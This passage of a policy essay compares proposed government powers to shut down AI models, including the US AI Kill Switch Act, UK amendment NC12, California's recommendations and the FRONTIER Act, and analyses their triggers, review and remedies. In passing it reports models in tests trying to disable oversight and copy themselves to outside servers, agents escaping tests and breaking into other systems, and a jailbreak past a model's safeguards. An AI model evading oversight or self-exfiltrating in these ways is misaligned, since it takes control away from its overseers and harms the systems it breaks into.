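The Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an order, ten times the maximum for other violations. The Secretary must offer a hearing before imposing this fine, but not before shutting down the model. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from the model would lose less by paying the fine than by obeying, but it could not defy the order for long because the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce it.

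### What the bill's supporters want from it

Advocacy groups endorsed the bill mainly because it would make companies build an off switch. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that developers who can shut down their own agents will win customers and move faster, saying, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." His argument is plausible for the technical requirement but less convincing for the government's power to use the switch, since a hospital may hesitate to rely on a model that an official can turn off for months.

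The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. They describe the poll as being about whether that capability should exist. The statements from supporters that Lieu's office published don't discuss appeals.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, pointed out that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Such results are among the best evidence in favor of a shutdown power, but they could not justify an order because of the exclusion for testing.

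Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argued that kill switch proposals in general had left it dangerously unclear who would use the power, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies who would use the power and, by listing possible actions, much of what it would shut off. But Klaassen and Frazier have a strong case that the Act leaves unclear when using the power would be justified.

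### Amendment NC12

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, told the House of Commons on 2 June that most people would be surprised to learn there was "no big red button" for shutting down a dangerous data centre, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). He had proposed a shutdown power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services and extends them to data centres. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, backed the amendment, Computer Weekly reported. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, also backed it.

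The text is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would allow the government to make regulations letting a minister, the Secretary of State, shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- someone or something has compromised the security or operation of an important network or information system;
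- an AI system has caused or contributed to this, and a data centre makes that system available to many people in the UK or to essential services;
- the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

All three must be true, so officials would find this trigger much harder to stretch than the American one. A coding agent that switched off a permission check would not meet it. The loosest phrase is "contributed to", which might cover a chatbot that helped a criminal gang write convincing emails before an attack on a hospital network. Even then, the attack would have to threaten a catastrophe.

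The trigger is also narrower than Sobel described. He told MPs that the power would apply when there was enough evidence that things "will go wrong", and that it would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. But the minister must believe that a compromise already exists. The AI system must be available to the public or to essential services, so a model that a company was still training in private would not qualify. The jailbreak of Fable 5 would not have met the test either unless someone had used it against a British network.

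NC12 calls these "last-resort powers" without requiring the minister to try anything else first. It has no proportionality rule, and it allows the minister to close an entire data centre, which may also hold the records of banks, shops and hospitals unconnected to the AI system. The US Supreme Court criticised Chicago for a similar excess in the 1908 poultry case.

The amendment is more careful about how a shutdown would work. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular exercises, the kind of preparation Colgan and colleagues wanted. Before reopening, a data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. These requirements are sensible after a real emergency, but they would prolong a shutdown that turned out to be a mistake.

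### Parliament within seven days, and perhaps a judge

After ordering a shutdown, the minister would have seven days to give Parliament a report with reasons and would have to try to arrange a debate in both Houses as soon as practicable. Lutnick never had to explain the June order publicly, so a written account within a week would be a considerable improvement. The minister would also find it hard to change the reasons afterwards. But NC12 requires a debate but not a vote, so the order would stay in force even if the debate went badly for the minister.

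The strongest protection in NC12 is an application to the High Court, which could confirm, vary or cancel the government's requirements and order compensation. No other shutdown power discussed so far expressly provides for compensation, the remedy a developer would most want after a mistaken order.

However, the amendment grants this right when officials use enforcement powers, such as closing premises or switching off systems themselves, because they believe that a data centre has broken or is about to break the rules. It does not expressly extend the right to the minister's original shutdown order. Read literally, a company whose premises officials had to close could ask for compensation, but a company that obeyed the order at once would have no special right to go to the High Court. This looks like a drafting mistake, and the regulations could perhaps correct it.

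A company that obeyed could still bring an ordinary judicial review, in which a judge asks whether the minister acted lawfully, rationally and fairly. English judges can act within days in urgent cases, but they seldom substitute their own decision for a minister's or award damages merely because a decision was unlawful. NC12 sets no deadline for the High Court in either kind of case.

### The government's reply

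The Commons debated the bill on 16 June, four days after Lutnick's letter. Some MPs were more worried about a shutdown power held abroad. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked how ministers would stop foreign decisions from derailing the government's digital plans, and cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 as an example, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). British users of Fable 5 had no say in the withdrawal and hardly any way to challenge it.

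MPs voted on three amendments that day. They voted 255 to 77 against one demanding a "digital sovereignty" strategy, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. The bill, which did not include Sobel's shutdown power, went to the House of Lords the next day, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026).

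Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a similar power in the Lords. He called it a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposal but also wanted the government to buy more British technology. He has a commercial interest in that, though Fable 5 had just shown that Britain's dependence on foreign technology is real.

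The government rejected the idea in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available or companies developed it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report. This is a good argument about models that run on American servers, which NC12 could not have reached anyway, but it is weaker for an agent running in a data centre near London and disrupting British hospitals. Switching off that data centre could help even if the same model were still available abroad.

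Ministers do not seem to have fully accepted their own argument that blocking access to an AI system within one country is ineffective. A week before they made it, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

The bill already lets ministers give directions for national security. In August Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister handling the bill in the Lords, proposed new wording that describes these as directions "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests", according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Ministers may have thought this general power made a special AI power unnecessary. If so, companies might be worse off, because a judge can check NC12's three conditions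 against the facts more easily than they can check a minister's view of national security.

On 19 October the government proposed another amendment, to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that detailed rules and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the government would get very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Inspections could give officials better evidence than the verbal account Anthropic says it received in June, but they would not stop a dangerous model.

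### California's recommendations

California began by asking whether companies could build a reliable switch. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. He gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models, with independent organisations checking the switch regularly. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that he was reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before.

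The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and went further than the order. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models under the proposals, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Four outside experts advised the agency, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford.

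Under the recommendations, the state could order a shutdown only when a model poses an imminent threat that its developer cannot or will not address. The order would stay in force while a court reviewed it. A company could contest a lesser order before having to obey it.

The condition about the developer is the most useful part because it would require officials to find out, before closing the service, whether the company could fix the problem, and a judge could check whether they had asked. Under California's rule, the dispute over whether Anthropic had refused to fix Fable 5 would have been central to the case, and officials would have had a strong reason to put their request in writing.

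The two-track procedure is reasonable, because a company can argue about a minor restriction without putting anyone in danger. But it gives officials a reason to call a threat imminent, since an order takes effect at once only if they do. Officials might start doing this routinely, as the FAA did with its revocations. Much would depend on how a future law defined "imminent" and how soon it required the court to rule.

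California may be better prepared than Washington to give that court independent evidence. The executive order also asked the agency to study placing independent verifiers inside AI laboratories. A verifier who had worked with a model for months could advise a judge within days. However, verifiers could become too friendly with laboratory staff, as the FBI and phone company employees did when they shared an office. Verifiers will also not start work soon, because the agency has until 1 May 2027 just to publish how organisations can apply.

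A California shutdown order could affect people well beyond the state. According to the executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, and a company that switches off a hosted model usually switches it off for everyone. Developers would probably argue that one state cannot decide what the rest of the country may use. California could also come into conflict with the federal government, for example if it ordered a model offline while federal agencies were relying on it.

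The recommendations have no legal force until the state legislature turns them into law. Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign a bill creating a shutdown power.

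## Which designs resist use on weaker cases

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced another bill in the House, a rival to the AI Kill Switch Act, NC12 and California's recommendations. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". In urgent cases the Secretary could do this by provisional order before hearing from the developer. The table compares that power with the older ones and the other proposals.

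| Power | Trigger | Reviewer | Review deadline | If nobody rules | Expiry date | Remedy for a wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and vitamin seizures | Unfit food; later also misleading labels | A court, afterwards | None | Continues | None | Return of goods or damages |
| Bank officer's suspension | Criminal charge plus a risk to depositors or confidence | The same agency | 90 days from request | Continues | End of the criminal case | Return to work |
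| Film ban under *Freedman* | Film outside constitutional protection | A judge, whom the censor must ask | Short and fixed in advance | Lapses | Shortest workable period | Permission to show the film |
| Export order on two Claude models | "Unacceptable risk" of diversion | Same department; a court on legal limits | None | Continues | None | Reversal |
| ChatGPT ban, Italy | Privacy violations and urgency | The authority's own board | 30 days | Lapses | None once ratified | End of the ban |
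| DeepSeek ban, Italy | Privacy violations | A court, if the company sues | None | Continues | None | End of the ban |
| GDPR Article 66 | Exceptional circumstances | Other European regulators, if asked | Two weeks | Lapses | Three months | End of the measure |
| AI Act Article 79 | Breach of the act's rules | The Commission, if someone objects | Six months | Continues | None | End of the ban |
| AI Act Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | EU General Court | None | Continues | None | Annulment |
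| Grok blocks | Sexual images without consent | None reported | None | Continues | None | Restored access |
| Temporary restraining order | Immediate, irreparable injury | The judge who issued it | 14 days, extendable once | Lapses | 28 days without consent | A bond, unless the government asked for the order |
| Supply-chain designation (§ 4713) | Possible manipulation of a product | The same secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | None | Continues | None | Reversal, but no lost sales |
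| FISA emergency surveillance | Urgency plus the ordinary standard | A judge | Seven days | Lapses | Seven days | Ban on using the material |
| Exigent letters | A claimed emergency | None | None | FBI keeps the records | None | Late deletion of some records |
| FDA device order | Serious harm more likely than not | The FDA | About five weeks | Continues | None | Cancellation |
| FDA food order | Reasonable probability of serious harm | A separate FDA officer, then the Commissioner | Hearing within two days | Continues | None | Cancellation |
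| Drug suspension | Imminent hazard | The health department, or a court | None | Continues | None | Restored approval |
| FAA emergency order | Emergency affecting air safety | A judge at a separate agency | Five days | Continues | None | Return of the certificate, sometimes legal fees |
| DEA suspension | Substantial likelihood of an immediate threat | The DEA, or a court | None | Continues | End of the revocation case | Return of the registration |
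| SEC trading suspension | Protection of investors | A court, usually too late | None | Lapses | Ten business days | Renewed trading |
| National emergency | The president's own finding | The president; Congress, subject to veto | Votes every six months, mostly ignored | Lapses unless the president renews | One year, renewable | End of the emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident | The same Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | Five days; none for the court | Continues | None | Reversal |
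| NC12 | Reasonable belief in a catastrophic compromise | The High Court in some cases | None for the court | Continues | None | Compensation in some cases |
| California's recommendations | Imminent threat the developer cannot or will not fix | A court | Not yet set | Continues | Not yet set | Not yet set |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Imminent catastrophic risk | The same Secretary | 30 days from request | Lapses | 45 days | End of the order |

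The order ends by default, without anyone acting, in only eight of the table's 25 rows. In two of those eight, trading suspensions and national emergencies, officials renewed their own orders for years. The table also lists only the written rules, which can make review look stronger than it is in practice. The FAA's five-day review by an outside judge looks like one of the strongest entries, but pilots almost never win.

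### Six routes to weaker cases

Officials can most easily stretch a power to weaker cases when its trigger is vague, because a reviewer then has little to measure the order against. The loose reading of "emergency" in aviation law is the clearest example. The DEA's stricter definition and NC12's three conditions prevent this, but both may also exclude some strong cases.

Obernolte's bill sets precise thresholds for the size of the harm. The model must present a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the harm itself could be years away as long as the risk is present or impending. That suits AI better than the DEA's definition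 does, but it means that "imminent" excludes very little. The bill also sets no minimum probability for a "foreseeable and material" risk.

Longer review deadlines matter less when an order ends automatically without approval. Congress extended FISA's limit from 24 hours to seven days, but investigators still have to stop if no judge approves by then. Where an order continues by default, each extra day burdens only the party subject to it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has another 30 to hold it and decide. The order lapses after 45 days at most, but under this schedule the 18-day order against Fable 5 could have ended before anyone had to rule on it.

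The Supreme Court blocked serial renewal in *Sloan*, and Obernolte's bill follows that ruling closely for provisional orders. The Secretary could not issue a second one against the same activity unless the facts were "materially different". Final orders last 90 days, but the Secretary could renew them indefinitely by making a new written finding each time. A court could review each renewal, whereas a president's yearly emergency notices are hard to challenge. Even so, the Secretary would be both requesting and granting the extension. The SEC's 30-day cap on emergency market rules better prevents serial renewal, because officials who face a lasting danger then have to use an ordinary procedure. Congress would first have to create such a procedure for AI.

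Informal pressure avoids all of these limits. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI described its position as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), and a judge cannot cancel a voluntary act. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee what might happen to a company that declined to cooperate. He said companies now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). His testimony came too late to show what OpenAI was thinking in June, but it makes compliance with later requests hard to regard as purely voluntary.

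The FDA's duty to report its formal recall letters exposes some of this pressure, and the FRONTIER Act goes further. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The rule covers any action with that "purpose or effect", and a developer could sue over an action that broke it. The rule has two gaps. Officials could give a different reason, as Lutnick did when he cited foreign military intelligence. A developer that agrees to a request in order to stay on good terms with the government is also unlikely to sue.

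One-sided hearings let weak evidence through even when the reviewer is independent and the deadline is short. The surveillance court missed the omissions about Carter Page, and the NTSB's judges have to assume that the FAA's facts are true. Judge Lin could reject the Pentagon's sabotage theory because Anthropic was there to answer it. Obernolte's bill would give the developer all the information the Secretary relied on and make the Secretary prove the case, but the Secretary would also hold the hearing or choose the hearing officer. Export law has the same lack of independence, since Anthropic's appeal over Fable 5 would have gone to Kessler, who defended the order to Congress about two weeks after it ended.

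The last route is withdrawal before judgment. Legion LegalTech dropped its suit once Fable 5 was back, as its law firm records in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An earlier export case ended similarly. In April 2007, while an appeal was pending, the State Department decided to end its policy of denying one applicant licences to export defence goods and services. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment, so the case left no ruling on the policy.

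Under *Sloan*, a court can sometimes still hear such a case, but only if the same party can reasonably expect another order. The FRONTIER Act would make withdrawal easier. Except for constitutional challenges to the law itself, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A Secretary could therefore take a model offline for six weeks and let the order lapse without court review. The public might not learn the reasons either, because the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and rescissions. Congress would still get a copy of each provisional order within three days.

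None of the powers in the table reliably blocks this route. Federal courts cannot give opinions on disputes that are over, so a rule requiring them to finish the case would probably not work. A right to compensation might work, because a developer with a claim for money still has a live dispute after the order ends.

### A worked example: why speed is not enough

The following numbers are an illustration and do not estimate any real danger. Suppose an official is deciding whether to shut down a model. There is a probability *p* that the danger is real, in which case the order avoids harm *H*. If the danger is not real, the shutdown costs *c* a day for the *d* days until a reviewer ends it. The official acts when

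*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *c* × *d*

Solving for *p* gives *cd* / (*H* + *cd*), the lowest probability at which the official will act. Let *H* be 1,000 and *c* be 10.

| Days until review | Where a similar period appears | Cost of a wrong shutdown | The official acts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | FAA emergency review | 50 | 4.8% |
| 7 | FISA | 70 | 6.5% |
| 45 | FRONTIER Act, longest provisional order | 450 | 31.0% |
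| 60 | Illustration only | 600 | 37.5% |
| 207 | AI Kill Switch Act, on the slow timetable | 2,070 | 67.4% |

Quick review reduces the harm from a mistaken order, so a sensible official will issue orders on weaker evidence. Cutting the wait for review from 60 days to five lets the official act on evidence about one-eighth as strong.

Faster review can reduce the total cost of mistaken orders even if it increases their number. Suppose there are 100 suspected dangers, with probabilities spread evenly between zero and 100%. With review after 60 days, the official shuts down 62 or 63 models, and about 20 of those orders are mistakes. With review after five days, the official shuts down about 95, and about 45 of those orders are mistakes. The total cost of the mistakes falls from roughly 11,700 to 2,300, so developers as a group might well prefer the faster review. But they would also face many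 more orders based on weak evidence, so a short deadline cannot by itself confine the power to strong cases.

A fixed trigger can keep orders from being used on weaker cases. If the law forbids an order below a 25% probability, the official with five-day review has to wait for 25% instead of acting at 4.8%. The official with 60-day review is unaffected, because that official already waits for 37.5%. A trigger therefore matters most when review is fast. A flat percentage would be a poor trigger, though, because it ignores the size of the harm. With *H* at 100,000 and five-day review, the official would want to act at about 0.05%, and most people would probably agree. A better trigger would specify the kinds of harm and the tests that count as evidence of them, and would require less certainty for the worst harms.

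Published findings work differently because they give the official something to lose from a mistake, however quickly the reviewer corrects it. Call this loss *f* and add it to *cd*. If the official minds the embarrassment of a published reversal as much as 200 units of harm, the threshold under five-day review rises from 4.8% to 20%.

The formula also assumes that the official cares about the losses of the developer and its users. An official who counts only a tenth of those losses will act at 0.5% with five-day review, and at 5.7% even with 60-day review. Compensation from the agency's own budget would raise those thresholds back to 4.8% and 37.5%, but no higher. If the money came from general taxation, the official might not notice it.

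The calculation also assumes that the official knows *p* and *H*, that the order prevents all the harm when the danger is real, and that a justified shutdown costs nothing. It assumes that losses build up evenly, that the only choice is a full shutdown, and that the reviewer is always right. Reviewers are plainly not always right, since two courts reached opposite conclusions about Anthropic's supply-chain designation. Losses are also unlikely to build up evenly, since some customers leave in the first week and never return. These lasting losses belong in *f*, and they are a reason to demand better evidence even when review is fast.

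If blocking one dangerous technique causes a loss of 1 a day, instead of the 10 assumed for a full shutdown, the threshold under five-day review drops to 0.5%. Officials could then reasonably order a narrow fix on evidence too weak to justify turning the model off.

### Do emergency powers tend to grow?

Legal scholars disagree about whether emergency powers normally expand in this way. Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, argued that the line between emergencies and ordinary life tends to break down. In his account, legislatures renew temporary laws until they become routine. Officials treat the powers they used in the last crisis as the starting point for the next one, so they ask for more. They also get used to the convenience of these powers and use them for other purposes.

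One of Gross's examples is the right to silence. Britain restricted it in Northern Ireland in 1988, citing terrorism, although the restrictions covered every criminal suspect there. In 1994 Parliament copied the provisions almost word for word for suspects elsewhere. Opponents struggled partly because many had not objected in 1988. Another example is Israel, where governments used emergency regulations mainly for security until the 1973 war, and afterwards almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters. Gross doubted in 2003 that the PATRIOT Act's end dates would make much difference, and Congress later made most of the expiring provisions permanent.

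Emergency powers can also outlast an expiry date without being renewed, which a count of renewals would miss. France ended its state of emergency in 2017, but according to *Permanent Emergency*, parliament first wrote several of the powers into ordinary law, including restrictions on people's movement without a warrant.

The best-known reply, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule's *Accommodating emergencies*, came the same year. It disputed the idea that emergencies work like a ratchet, with executive power rising in each crisis and never fully falling back. Posner and Vermeule objected that nobody had identified a mechanism that lets power rise and then stops it from falling, and that the theory requires people to keep agreeing to emergency measures without foreseeing the result. They thought long-term changes in technology and population better explained the growth of executive power, and pointed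 out that individual rights may have grown over time too. Vermeule (2008) later argued that executives usually do gain authority in an emergency, and that what matters is whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

The cases in the table do not fit a one-way ratchet. DEA suspensions fell sharply, the SEC stopped renewing its trading suspensions after *Sloan*, and Canada let two police powers lapse, though it later revived them. FISA supports Vermeule's framing of the question, since its current one-week limit may be about what a careful legislature would have chosen at the start.

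Gross's account of convenience nevertheless fits the SEC's renewals, the FAA's revocations and the FBI's exigent letters very well. These histories also suggest the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule said was missing. The officials who found the power convenient could extend it without a new law or anyone else's consent, and the people it harmed had no quick way to object. Expansion usually slowed when someone else had to approve it or made it public. At the DEA, the agency's own lawyers slowed it.

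So whether emergency powers expand seems to depend a good deal on their design, which is a more hopeful view than Gross's and a less relaxed one than Posner and Vermeule's. But a collection of famous cases will exaggerate how often powers expand, because those that do attract lawsuits and audits. Most of the table also concerns business regulation, while both articles were mainly about war and terrorism.

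Posner and Vermeule concluded that judges should defer more to the executive in emergencies so that it can act quickly and decisively. That is a good argument for letting officials act before a hearing, but it is much weaker once the order is in force, since a judge who examines a shutdown a week later has not slowed it down. Their best remaining point is that officials who expect a strict judge may wait for more proof than the law requires, as some FDA staff did. Stating clearly how much evidence is enough would address that problem better than having judges accept whatever officials bring.

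Gross also wanted to keep emergency measures out of ordinary law. Gross proposed that officials facing a catastrophe could openly act outside the law, then ask the public to approve or condemn their actions. Lutnick's order did nearly the opposite, stretching an existing law and leaving the public to learn the reasons from leaks and social media. Few governments would adopt Gross's plan for AI, but an ordinary statute can still require officials to explain their actions openly afterwards.

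### Evidence that officials want to keep secret

Officials may know from an informant or an intercepted message that a foreign intelligence service is trying to use a model. They may lose the source if they disclose this to the developer, but showing the evidence only to a judge makes the hearing one-sided again.

Obernolte's bill requires the Secretary to give the developer "all information" behind the order, with no exception for classified material, although reports to Congress may include a classified annex. Officials would have to arrange security clearances for some of the developer's staff or build their case on evidence they could share. Congress might well add an exception before passing such a law. Britain has a compromise for some cases, where a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the party who isn't allowed to see it. The advocate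 generally cannot discuss that evidence with the party, which is a serious handicap when only the party understands the technology.

Much of the evidence in an AI case need not be secret from the developer, because anyone with access to a model can run it to find out what it does. The secrets are mostly about who wants to misuse the model and how officials know. A reviewer could therefore hear both sides on what the model can do, and hear only the intelligence in private. In June, a reviewer could have heard both sides on most of the jailbreak argument, since Anthropic had already reviewed a demonstration. If the government failed to show that the model gives special help with misuse, the reviewer might not need the intelligence at all, because a foreign spy would gain little from using the model.

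The public is a different audience because publishing a jailbreak tells people how to repeat it. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary remove such details from a published order but requires an explanation of what kind of material was removed and why. Readers could still learn that officials had found a way past the safeguards, how serious they judged it to be and whether the developer disagreed.

### Reviewers who can test a model

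The US government has people who can test frontier models quickly. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, ran more tests on GPT-5.6 before the government lifted the limits on it. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A similar arrangement could support a review of an emergency order.

The difficulty is that CAISI's staff would be checking their own Secretary's order. Kessler's testimony also leaves their role in June unclear, including whether they had tested the jailbreak before the letter went out. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" but pointed to CAISI when members asked whether the export bureau had done its own analysis. According to S&P Global, the order also did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review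 export licence applications.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire licensed independent verifiers with continuing access to their records and assessments. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Such a referral could serve the same purpose as the grand jury's indictment in *Mallen*, but the Secretary could issue an order without one. The verifier would also depend on the developer for its fee and on a Commerce official for its licence. A judge would do better to choose an adviser before any emergency, from verifiers that had not worked for that developer.

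The judge can also narrow the technical question. In a case like Fable 5's, a neutral tester could run the reported technique a fixed number of times, record how often it produced working attack code, and then give the same task to other public models. Anthropic did roughly this itself, and repeating it should take only days. The judge could then see whether the government's own example held up. Zero successes would not prove the model safe, because attackers can try many more times than a tester.

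The law has to settle how much the comparison with other models counts. Obernolte's bill excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form, but only "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model), so Anthropic's comparison with other models would not qualify. The drafters may have wanted to stop each company from excusing its model by pointing to its rivals, which makes sense only if officials intend to act against all the companies.

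### Models that change during the review

Anthropic had changed Fable 5's safeguards by the time Lutnick withdrew the June order, so officials could let the model return without deciding whether the order had been justified. A reviewer needs to examine the original version to judge whether the order was justified, and the changed version to avoid keeping a repaired model offline.

Reviewers can examine the old version only if someone has kept it. The AI Kill Switch Act's rule on preserving weights and usage data would not have been enough for Fable 5, whose reported flaw was in its safeguards. A preservation rule should therefore also cover the classifiers, instructions and settings in use when the order arrived.

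Developers could also try to escape an order by changing a model slightly and releasing it under a new name. The FRONTIER Act prevents this by automatically extending an order to modified versions, and to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. The same rule could also apply to a model the developer has genuinely fixed, which would stay offline until the Secretary agreed to release it. But the bill makes getting a model released easier than it was for Anthropic. Each order must state what would end it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. A developer can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

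Officials could avoid much of the delay by using another part of the bill, which lets them write a restriction that applies only while a particular safeguard is missing. For example, an order could forbid Anthropic to offer Fable 5 without a filter for the reported technique. The company could then restore the service as soon as the filter worked, without asking permission. The order would need to specify how effective the filter had to be, since no filter is likely to block every attempt.
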